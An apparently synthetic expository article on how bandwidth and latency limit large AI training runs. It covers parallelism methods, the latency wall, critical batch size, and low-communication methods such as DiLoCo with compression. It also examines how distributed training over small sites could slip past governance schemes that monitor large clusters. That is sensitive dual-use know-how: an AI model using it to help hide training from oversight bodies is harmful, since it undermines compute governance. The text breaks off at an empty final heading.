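# Network bandwidth and latency as limits on AI training and as a means of governing it

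## How AI chips exchange data during training

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips because no single chip can hold such a model or finish the computation in a human lifetime. The chips work on one shared problem, so they must constantly exchange intermediate results. The speed and delay of the links between them limit how large a training run can grow and how far apart the chips can be. Engineers try to design around these limits. The limits also matter to people who work on AI governance, because if nobody can train a powerful model without a certain kind of network, governments may be able to regulate that network or search for it.

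### One step of training

A language model is mostly a series of matrix multiplications arranged in layers, and the numbers in the matrices are its parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. It is now well behind the best models, but it is a good running example because DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and a later paper on the hardware give unusually full figures for both the model and its network.

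Training adjusts a model's parameters, while inference runs the finished model to produce output. At each training step, the chips run a batch of text, already split into tokens (words or pieces of words), forward through the model's layers to get predictions. They then work backward through the layers to compute which small change to each parameter would reduce the error. This list of changes, called the gradient, has one entry per parameter, so it is about as large as the model itself. The chips must apply it before the next step can begin.

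Batches are large. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used about 3.2 million tokens per batch, equivalent to 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy* according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026). For most of its training, DeepSeek-V3 used batches of 15,360 sequences of up to about 4,000 tokens each, or about 63 million tokens per batch. At that batch size, training on its 14.8 trillion tokens of text would take roughly 235,000 steps.

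The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and by that rule its training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Why one chip is not enough

Memory is the first limit that chips reach when training a large model. Besides the parameters, they must store the gradient and the running averages that the training software uses to compute each update. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter for a common setup. At that rate, a model with 535 billion parameters needs about 8,600 GB, and the NVIDIA B200 chips that trained it hold about 200 GB each. NVIDIA's current Rubin chip has 288 GB, so the same model would still fill 30 of them, before counting any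 intermediate results.

Training a large model on one chip would also take too long. DeepSeek-V3's main training phase took 2.664 million chip-hours, which is 54 days on the company's 2,048 chips or 304 years on a single chip.

### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second. Latency is the delay before data arrives, however little of it there is. The time for one exchange is roughly the sum of two terms:

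time = latency + (amount of data ÷ bandwidth)

The time needed to send a large message depends almost entirely on its size and the available bandwidth. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) omits latency from its model of communication time on the grounds that it is small at the message sizes typical in training. For a tiny message, or a long chain of small ones, latency accounts for nearly all of the time.

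Spending more money helps increase bandwidth much more than it helps reduce latency. A developer can add bandwidth by laying more links side by side, but the first bit arrives no sooner over a hundred parallel cables than over one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) conclude in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that bandwidth usually becomes the bottleneck first and that latency is harder to overcome.

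Network engineers measure data in bits, while chip makers often use bytes. A byte is 8 bits, so a 400 Gbit/s link moves 50 GB per second.

### Four ways to divide the work

There are four main ways to spread training over many chips, and large runs combine them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that the list is complete for models built from matrix multiplications. Developers can split a single multiplication across chips, along either the data or the parameter matrix, or they can assign different multiplications to different chips, by layer or by "expert". To compare the traffic each method creates, Avesani and colleagues use a toy model with 128 million parameters (about the size of the smallest GPT-2) on eight chips.

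In data parallelism, copies of the model train on different parts of the batch and then combine their gradients, so that every copy makes the same update. The exchange is as large as the model, or 256 MB in the toy case, but happens only once per step. The operation that adds up all the gradients and returns the total to every chip is called all-reduce, and software can organise it in several ways. In a ring, each chip passes pieces of the gradient to its neighbour and sends nearly twice the gradient's size in total, however many chips take part. But a ring of 2,048 chips needs 4,094 consecutive rounds, while a tree-shaped exchange needs about 22, so trees work better for small messages and rings for large ones. Because gradients are large, data parallelism depends on bandwidth and hardly at all on latency. A chip in the toy case computes for about 0.6 seconds per step, and a link of around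 6 Gbit/s would move the gradient in the same time.

Plain data parallelism requires every chip to hold the whole model in memory. A common variant splits the parameters across the chips, and each chip fetches the ones it lacks just before using them. This variant generates about 1.5 times as much traffic between chips as plain data parallelism.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which pass intermediate results along. Each boundary in the toy case carries 50 MB forward and 50 MB back for each portion of the batch, and only neighbours exchange data. This volume is modest, but a chip late in the line sits idle until work reaches it. If p stages handle a batch in m slices, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for a share (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. With eight stages, that share falls from seven eighths with a single slice to 18% with 32 slices. A slow or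 distant link lengthens the wait, but using more slices can offset some of the delay.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across the chips, so every chip computes part of every layer. The chips must combine their results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In the toy model's forward pass, this requires a 50 MB all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds. To keep up, each chip would need about 470 Gbit/s of bandwidth, some 80 times what data parallelism needs for the same model, and any latency would add to the time each exchange takes. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) advises users of Argonne National Laboratory's machines to keep tensor parallelism inside one server. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, measured a 43% drop in throughput when the traffic moved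 from NVIDIA's in-server links to an ordinary cluster network.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training. It used H800 chips, a version of NVIDIA's H100 with the links inside the server cut from 900 to 400 GB/s for regulatory reasons. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) attributes the choice to these slower links.

Expert parallelism is used for models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters called experts. A small component called the router assigns each token to a few experts, 8 out of 256 in DeepSeek-V3. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) counts two exchanges per expert layer in the forward pass, one in each direction, and the backward pass adds two more.

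Expert traffic in DeepSeek-V3 can reach 314 TB in the forward pass of a single training step, more than 200 times the size of the gradient. The model has 58 expert layers, and each step processes 63 million tokens. At each of these layers, a token's data is a list of 7,168 numbers, which travel to at most four servers at 1 byte each and return at 2 bytes each. Spread over 2,048 chips at the 40 GB/s each achieves in practice, this traffic takes nearly 4 seconds of a 20-second step. DeepSeek hides most of that time by having the chips compute on one slice of data while another is in transit. Without such measures, expert traffic can take up to 60% of training time on servers with eight chips, according to an NVIDIA figure cited by SkyPilot. The messages are mostly large, so bandwidth matters more here than latency. *Communicate the Change* (2026) finds the same when a model processes long prompts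 in inference.

Developers run tensor and expert parallelism over the fastest links available. Pipeline stages can sit further apart, and data parallelism can span the longest distances, so when a training run extends over slower links, the data crossing them is usually gradients.

### The levels of links

A server is one machine with several chips. A pod is a group of chips with fast links to each other, a site is one physical location, and a cluster is all the chips linked for one job. Until recently a pod was usually a single server with eight chips, but in NVIDIA's current design it is a rack with 72 chips.

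| Link | Bandwidth each way | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Within a pod, per chip | 12–14 Tbit/s | a few microseconds |
| Between racks, per chip | 1.6 Tbit/s (400 Gbit/s for DeepSeek-V3) | a few microseconds |
| Fibre between sites | 400 or 800 Gbit/s per wavelength of light, tens of Tbit/s per pair of fibres | about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km |
| Home internet | about 100 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s, often less for uploads | often tens of milliseconds |

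The range in the first row comes from two NVIDIA figures. NVIDIA lists 3.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) per chip, counting both directions, for the newest generation of its in-rack link, NVLink, and marks the number as preliminary. Its product page for the rack gives 3 TB/s. The H100, two generations earlier, had 0.9 TB/s. The figure of 1.6 terabits per second between racks is from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

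Chips have much less bandwidth between pods than within them, but the latency is almost the same. On the B200 racks that Wojdyla describes, a chip has 18 times more bandwidth inside the rack than out of it. In DeepSeek's test on its own cluster, a 64-byte message took 3.3 microseconds over NVLink and between 2.8 and 3.7 microseconds over the network that joins the servers.

Data takes longer to travel between sites than within one. Light moves through the glass of an optical fibre at about 204,000 km per second, compared with 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so it takes 4.9 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km, or about 10 for a round trip. Real cables add some delay because they take detours, and the equipment along them adds a little more. Hollow-core fibre, in which light travels through air, would cut the one-way delay to about 3.4 milliseconds, and no technology can go much below that.

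Data takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel between sites 1,000 km apart, over a thousand times the delay inside a data centre. That is about as long as a chip spends on one matrix multiplication in a large training run, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put at 1 to 10 milliseconds. Tensor parallelism is hopeless at this distance because chips training the toy model would repeatedly compute for 1.5 milliseconds and then wait at least 5. Data parallelism exchanges gradients only once per step, so a few 5-millisecond delays are negligible in a 20-second step. Its difficulty over long distances is the amount of data the sites must exchange.

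### Sending one gradient

At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient of a 671-billion-parameter model is 1.34 TB, or 10.7 trillion bits. Sending it once takes about 27 seconds at 400 Gbit/s, 7 minutes at 25 Gbit/s, and 30 hours at 100 Mbit/s, the speed of a decent home connection.

DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips finished an entire training step in 19.9 seconds, less time than a single 400 Gbit/s link would need to carry the gradient once. An all-reduce sends nearly twice that much data. Over the home connection, 235,000 steps with one transfer each would take about 800 years.

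Each of the cluster's 2,048 chips had its own 400 Gbit/s link. If all of them carry an equal share of the transfer, each sends 655 MB and the exchange takes about 13 milliseconds. The time depends on the total capacity between the groups of chips that have to combine their gradients. Two sites connected at 400 Gbit/s would need 27 seconds, but leasing enough fibre to reach 40 Tbit/s would cut that to 0.3 seconds. These figures assume a full exchange at every step. Methods such as DiLoCo exchange data less often by letting copies of a model train separately for many steps before combining their changes.

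### From fast links to large sites

The arithmetic above is the basis for using these limits in governance. If training a powerful model needs fast links, and fast links are practical only over short distances or on expensive fibre, then the chips have to sit together in large numbers. NVIDIA estimates 40,000 Rubin chips for a site that draws 100 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 80,000 American homes. Such a site needs a grid connection or its own power plant, cooling equipment and many deliveries, so outsiders have a fair chance of noticing it. Inspectors can also visit it, which would hardly be possible if the chips were scattered over thousands of private addresses. Inference sends far less data between pods than training does, so a rule on the links might restrain large training runs without affecting ordinary use of AI.

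This reasoning depends on engineering facts that can change. It fails if developers learn to train equally good models over slow links, or if they can hide a large site or split it into small ones that nobody would think to inspect.

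## How large a single training run can grow before communication stops it

A training run can become too large for its network even when all its chips are in one building. Developers want a run to finish within a few months, because after that its hardware and methods start to go out of date. Runs rarely last more than six months, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper by Epoch AI, where Erdil worked. If the duration is fixed, a bigger run needs more chips, and at some point the chips take longer to move data than to do arithmetic.

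### Why extra chips help less and less

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph model a three-month training run. They assume that developers follow the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding that a given amount of computation yields the best model when there are about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters trained on 20N tokens takes 120 × N² FLOP.

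Suppose a developer makes a model ten times larger and keeps the batch size the same. The model needs ten times as much text, so training takes ten times as many steps, each with ten times as much arithmetic, for 100 times the computation in total. To finish in the same time, the developer needs 100 times as many chips, and each step must take a tenth as long. Each chip then does a tenth as much arithmetic per step.

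Small shares are inefficient because shrinking a matrix multiplication reduces the arithmetic faster than it reduces the data moved. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows and columns takes about 2d³ operations, but the chip moves only 3d² numbers (two matrices in and one out). If d halves, the arithmetic falls to an eighth and the data only to a quarter, so the chip moves twice as much data per operation. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory. At one byte per number, it has to wait for data when the matrices are smaller than about 900 on a side. The links between servers are much slower than memory, so the threshold for them is far higher. For a server with eight H100s, it is a block of parameters about 26,000 on a side.

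Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that finds the fastest combination of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism for a given cluster, then searches for the smallest cluster that can finish the run in three months. They measure utilisation, the share of the chips' rated arithmetic speed that the run uses. For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, utilisation on H100 servers falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain when the run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For sparse models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters for each token, this happens at 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Even at full rated speed, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy about 2.5 million H100s for the three months.

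Faster chips can lower this limit. A training run on A100s, the H100's predecessor, can reach 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP before utilisation drops. In the simplified formula that accompanies the program, the limit rises with the fourth power of network bandwidth and the square of memory bandwidth, and falls with the fourth power of arithmetic speed. Between the two generations, a server's arithmetic speed roughly tripled while its network and memory bandwidth about doubled. NVIDIA has since increased all three and moved from 8-chip servers to 72-chip racks, so the 2024 figure is only a rough guide to current hardware. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the uncertainty of their simplified formulas at one or two orders of magnitude. They also assume that chips never fail and that tokens spread evenly over the experts, and both assumptions raise the estimated limit.

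### The latency wall

Above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a training run becomes wasteful, but a developer who accepts the waste can keep scaling. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model has a harder limit at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, which they call the latency wall. A three-month run cannot exceed this limit, however many chips it uses.

The wall exists because training steps, and the layers within each step, have to run in order. The derivation takes four lines:

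- The number of steps is the training data divided by the batch size. With 20 tokens per parameter, that is 20N ÷ B, where B is the batch size in tokens.
- Each layer involves two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two rounds of them in the backward pass. If each takes at least a time t, a step through L layers takes at least 4 × L × t.
- The whole run therefore takes at least 80 × N × L × t ÷ B.
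- If the run may last no longer than T, the largest possible model has N = T × B ÷ (80 × L × t) parameters.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set t to 9 microseconds. About half of this is overhead inside the chip, because they measured that even a very small matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds on an A100. The rest allows for the network. Epoch AI combines this value with 120 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and a three-month training run. The formula then gives a model of about 370 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Training it would take nearly 2 billion steps of 4.3 milliseconds each.

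Computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so doubling the number of parameters the formula allows would quadruple the maximum computation. The table applies the formula to a three-month run.

| Change | Largest model (parameters) | Latency wall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None: 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers, 9 microseconds | 370 trillion | 1.6 × 10³¹ |
| Batch of 8 million tokens | 730 trillion | 6 × 10³¹ |
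| Batch of 40 million tokens | 3,700 trillion | 1.6 × 10³³ |
| 60 layers | 730 trillion | 6 × 10³¹ |
| Delay of 0.9 microseconds | 3,700 trillion | 1.6 × 10³³ |
| Delay of 5 milliseconds, as over 1,000 km of fibre | 0.7 trillion | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The last row applies only if the chips exchange data over that distance at every layer, which developers avoid when they train across several sites.

Latency starts to reduce efficiency at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, before training reaches the wall. Schedules that keep every chip in a pipeline busy take longer than the fastest possible schedule, so an efficient run has less time to spare.

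Real runs are far from this limit. DeepSeek-V3 has about 60 layers, so the formula gives a minimum of 2.2 milliseconds per training step. The actual steps took 19.9 seconds, about 9,000 times as long.

A developer could get past the wall by training a huge model on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, which would take fewer steps. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the same computation would produce a worse model. In practice, developers have used more tokens per parameter, since a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run afterwards. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens for each parameter in use. For a given amount of computation, a higher ratio means more steps, and at 400 tokens per parameter the wall in the first row of the table would be 20 times lower.

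Using fewer layers would help, but there is little evidence on how much it would hurt performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had to infer the usual number of layers from the models in the Chinchilla study, where it grew roughly as the 0.27 power of the number of parameters. That study did not test whether shallower models would have done as well.

### How large a batch can usefully be

The batch size matters most because a larger batch relaxes both limits, though developers cannot increase it freely. A larger batch reduces the number of steps, so a run can grow larger before it reaches the latency wall. It also gives each chip more data to work on at a time, so utilisation starts to fall at a larger scale.

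The gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the one that all text would give. With a small batch the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch improves it enough to halve the number of steps. Once the estimate is already good, more data barely improves it. The critical batch size marks the transition. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a definition that goes back to a 2018 paper by McCandlish and colleagues:

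data needed = minimum data × (1 + B ÷ critical batch size)

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size ÷ B)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of steps. Quadrupling the batch size raises the data to five times the minimum but only cuts the steps to 1.25 times the minimum, so the run takes 2.5 times as much arithmetic for 37.5% fewer steps.

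Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows slowly, with the 1/6 power of the computation in a run. They called for better measurements, and several groups have since published some. Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip maker Cerebras, trained hundreds of small models on between 20 and 1,280 tokens per parameter. They found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data and does not depend on the size of the model. This is in line with an earlier fit by Zhang and colleagues (2024), which Bergsma and colleagues quote as 22.91 × D^0.47 for D tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that the number of steps needed at a given batch size depends on the amount of data but hardly on the size of the model.

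For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a batch size of about 35 million tokens. DeepSeek used 63 million, so either it accepted some waste or the formula, which comes from a model with 302 million parameters, gives too low a figure at that scale. The batch size of 4 million tokens in the latency calculation therefore looks dated. With DeepSeek-V3's own batch size, layers and ratio of data to parameters, the latency limit rises to about 8 × 10³² FLOP.

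In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during a run. They took saved copies of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from various points in training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did no worse than the smaller ones. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. They then retrained the smaller model, starting with a small batch size and doubling it twice. It ended up slightly better than the original with 43% fewer steps.

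The levelling-off is hard to reconcile with steady growth, because if the critical batch size stops rising partway through a run, training for longer should eventually stop raising its average. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve is compatible with the square-root law.

The usable batch size also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that the Muon optimiser keeps working at much larger batch sizes than AdamW, the usual choice, and reached a lower error with them than AdamW did with smaller ones. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches of up to 2 million tokens in a run of only 10.4 billion tokens and found almost no loss of quality, although Zhang and colleagues' formula would put the critical batch size for that run at 1.2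 million. But Foreman shows a 2-billion-parameter run with large batches in which Muon became unstable after about 1.1 trillion tokens. Foreman also warns that jobs on about 2,000 of a supercomputer's servers already exceed the critical batch size, and advises users to split the model itself instead of adding more data parallelism.

If the critical batch size grows as Zhang and colleagues found, Epoch AI calculates that utilisation starts to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. A still faster growth rate, which DeepSeek published in early 2024, would raise that threshold to 3 × 10³³, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard that rate as rather optimistic. The 3 × 10³⁰ estimate now has the most experimental support, so the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁸ is probably too low. But that estimate is a long extrapolation from the published experiments, which used models with a few billion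 parameters at most. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would use about 3,200 trillion tokens, over 200 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI suspects that the leading companies have better, unpublished measurements.

### What money can buy

When bandwidth is the bottleneck, adding chips and links makes a cluster less efficient but still faster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation is then inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips do the work between four and five times as fast. Once latency is the bottleneck, adding chips no longer speeds up the work.

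Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better hardware could cut latency about tenfold at most without a very different technology, because the delay between two chips would then be only a few times longer than the time a chip takes to read its own memory. A tenfold cut would raise the latency wall by a factor of 100. Progress has been slow, and latency improved the least of the main measures of chip performance between 2017 and 2024, according to Epoch AI.

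Bandwidth and latency also each limit the gain from improving the other. In the simulations for dense models, connecting all H100s at the speed of the links inside a server raises the limit on efficient training runs from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Cutting all delays to a tenth without adding bandwidth raises it only to 10²⁹. Doing both raises it to 5 × 10³¹, about 2,500 times the starting point.

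Cost is likely to stop developers before latency does. At the 2024 rental price of about $3.50 per hour for an H100, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars. At the same rate, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost at least $20 billion, and one at the latency wall at least $20 trillion. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, but they would have to be many times cheaper before anyone could afford a run at the latency wall.

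### The forecast and the runs of 2026

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With training runs growing four- to fivefold each year, it expected them to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years. That 400-fold increase would take closer to four years at that pace, so runs would reach that size in 2028. They would reach around 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026.

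Many of the best models of 2026 are well below that line. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some of the most capable models anywhere. He adds that outside estimates of Anthropic's training runs have usually been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the models took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

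Kaplan's "most" leaves room for larger runs, but companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders can only guess the size of the largest. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guesses that training Claude Fable 5.0, an earlier version of Anthropic's strongest public model, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the company's next large model, whose training it has postponed to January 2027. These estimates are loose: before Anthropic released its figures, Nesov had expected 6 × 10²⁷. If the new guess is right, that run would be back on Epoch AI's trend line but still 13 times smaller than a run large enough for utilisation to start falling.

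Nobody has tested the forecast yet, because no company has hit the limit, and there is no sign that the limit kept their runs small. Companies found ways to get more out of each operation, and Kaplan still describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If a company combined the better algorithms with much larger clusters, its runs could approach 2 × 10²⁸ operations within a few years.

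Small training runs are more of a problem for governance than large ones. In the LessWrong post, the pseudonymous backslashN argues that the Anthropic figures are bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. Nesov estimates that the algorithms that became available in 2026 need about a third as much computation for the same result, so matching Fable 5.0 would still take around 10²⁶ FLOP.

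A three-month training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 37,000 chips running at the speed DeepSeek's achieved. A 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips, which are much faster, so one such site has more than enough computing power for the run. Its internal network should not become a serious obstacle until a run is 200 times larger. A developer who wanted to avoid having one large site would have to connect several small ones over much slower links.

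## Training methods that communicate less

Small sites joined by slow links cannot combine gradients at every step, but they may not need to. In low-communication training, each copy of the model trains alone for many steps before the copies are combined. This changes what the model learns as well as how the data travels. The model loses some quality, and how much depends mainly on how long the copies train alone and how many there are.

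### From local SGD to DiLoCo

The simplest such method is local SGD (stochastic gradient descent). Each copy of the model repeatedly computes a gradient on a batch from its own share of the data and applies it, and from time to time all copies replace their parameters with the average. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that for convex problems this takes no more computation than exchanging gradients at every step, even when the number of exchanges falls by a factor of up to about the square root of the number of steps. For a run of 235,000 steps, like DeepSeek-V3's, that factor would be roughly 485.

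A convex problem has an error surface shaped like a single bowl, so copies of a model that drift apart are still heading for the same lowest point. This is not guaranteed for language models. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the example of two copies that descend into parallel valleys, so that their average can land on the hill between them. Only experiments could show whether averaging copies works for language models.

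At Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, got it to work by using two optimisers. Each copy trains with the usual AdamW optimiser for H steps. It then compares its parameters with the ones it started from, and the copies average these changes. An outer optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and applies it to the shared parameters, from which every copy starts its next round. With M copies, where θ stands for the parameters, one round ends with this calculation:

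change in copy m: Δₘ = θ(old) − θₘ

average change: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M

momentum: v(new) = μ × v(old) + Δ

shared parameters: θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (Δ + μ × v(new))

The momentum v carries part of the earlier rounds' changes forward, so the shared parameters move faster in a direction that the copies' changes share round after round. A typical value of μ is 0.9. The outer learning rate η sets how far the shared parameters move. If μ is 0 and η is 1, the formulas reduce to plain averaging, which did poorly in the DiLoCo experiments. The copies don't exchange AdamW's running averages, so an exchange is only as large as the model.

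In the main experiment, a model with 150 million parameters first trained normally for 24,000 steps. Eight copies of it then trained for another 64,000 steps each and exchanged their changes every 500 steps, or 128 times. Douillard and colleagues measured the result by perplexity, where a score of 15 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while data parallelism with the same data and computation reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much. Only a single copy trained for eight times as many steps did better, reaching 14.72 but taking eight times as long.

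DiLoCo also worked well when the copies trained on different kinds of text. In the experiment above, each copy trained on its own cluster of similar documents, and dividing the text randomly instead did not improve the final result.

### Longer intervals and more copies

Raising H, the number of steps between exchanges, reduces traffic and makes the model only slightly worse. In the 2023 experiments, perplexity was only 2.9% higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50. But these models were tiny, and the tests with more copies also used more data and computation, so they could not show how much adding copies by itself worsens the model.

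In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test, in which they fixed the amount of training text at 20 tokens per parameter and split each batch among the copies. The copies exchanged changes every 30 steps. The researchers tuned the settings separately for seven model sizes up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The table shows the change in loss (the average error in predicting the next token) relative to data parallelism.

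| Model size (parameters) | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

A small percentage difference in loss corresponds to a much larger percentage difference in computation. In these experiments, the loss under data parallelism fell with about the 0.095 power of model size, and computation grows with the square of model size. Data parallelism would therefore reach a 1.1% higher loss with about 20% less computation. A gap of 0.3% corresponds to about 6% less computation, and the 3.9% gap in the top row to about 55% less.

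The penalty shrinks as models grow, but it may not reach zero. With four copies, it stayed near 0.3% between 2.4 and 10 billion parameters. The good results with two copies are also partly due to the outer optimiser, which helps even with a single copy. That setup beat ordinary training at every size, by 0.4% at 2.4 billion parameters. Two copies did slightly worse than a single copy with an outer optimiser at 2.4 billion parameters and equally well at 10 billion.

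Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to all their tuned runs, and it implies that each doubling of the number of copies wastes about 15% of the computation. This is an average over small and large models, so it probably overstates the waste for large ones. They tried at most eight copies.

The same experiments tested intervals of 1 to 300 steps between exchanges. Exchanging at every step did worst. Among the other intervals, longer ones gave a higher loss, but the increase was smaller for larger models. DiLoCo also tolerated larger batches than data parallelism, so a developer with enough chips could finish training sooner even where the network was not a constraint.

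### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces total traffic by a factor of H, but the traffic comes in bursts, and during each one the chips sit idle until the whole model has crossed the link. Charles and colleagues simulated a model of DeepSeek-V3's size with 20-second steps. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, data parallelism needed links of 687 Gbit/s, and DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 72 Gbit/s. The required bandwidth fell only about tenfold, although the copies exchanged data a hundred times less often, because data parallelism can send the gradients of some layers while the chips still work on others.

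In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed most of this waiting. They divided the model into three-layer fragments and sent each across the link on its own schedule. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, one would cross at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. In a 24-layer model, three-layer fragments reduce peak traffic eightfold.

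The copies also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined version arrives a few steps later, each copy blends it with its own current parameters, which have changed in the meantime. In a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The recommended maximum is five steps. If each step takes several seconds, that is far longer than the delay any cable on Earth would add.

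Finally, Streaming DiLoCo shrinks each exchanged number to 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the size. The receiver adds the numbers at 32 bits, so rounding errors do not accumulate in the sum.

The full Streaming DiLoCo method matched data parallelism when training a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of text, with both reaching a loss of 2.45. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 TB of data, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 TB. Douillard and colleagues calculated that over a 1 Gbit/s link, data parallelism would take 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo under 9, compared with 6.75 hours on a perfect network. The test used only two copies of the model, which is the easiest case.

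In simulations, the method needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s of bandwidth as the model grew from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, while data parallelism's needs rose from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. Larger models take longer per training step, which leaves more time for an exchange to finish in the background.

The parts of the method depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test of the overlap without the fragments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training broke down after about 900 steps with H = 100, and after about 500 steps with H = 30 and the outer learning rate from the original paper. Splitting the model apparently keeps training stable when updates arrive late, presumably because only a small part of the model is out of date at any moment.

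### Compression with error feedback

Sending fewer bits per number works only up to a point. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) compared several bit widths on a model with 2 billion parameters. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09%. At 2 bits the loss rose by 32% and at 1 bit by 83%, which made the model useless.

To go further, a developer can send only some of the numbers, for instance the largest ones. On its own this does harm: Streaming DiLoCo's developers found it significantly worse than sending every number at 4 bits. Error feedback repairs much of the damage by having each copy remember what it left out and add it to the next exchange. If e is the remembered remainder, each round works like this:

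sent = compress(Δ + e)

e(new) = Δ + e − sent

Suppose a copy sends only numbers of at least 1, and one parameter changes by 0.3 in every round. With error feedback, the copy adds up the unsent changes, reaching 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and sends 1.2 in the fourth round. Without error feedback, the other copies would never receive these changes.

According to Rahman, the independent participants who trained the model Covenant-72B over the public internet achieved 146-fold compression in this way with negligible loss of quality. Rahman's model of distributed training assumes 150-fold compression and deducts only 1% of the computation for it.

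### How little traffic remains

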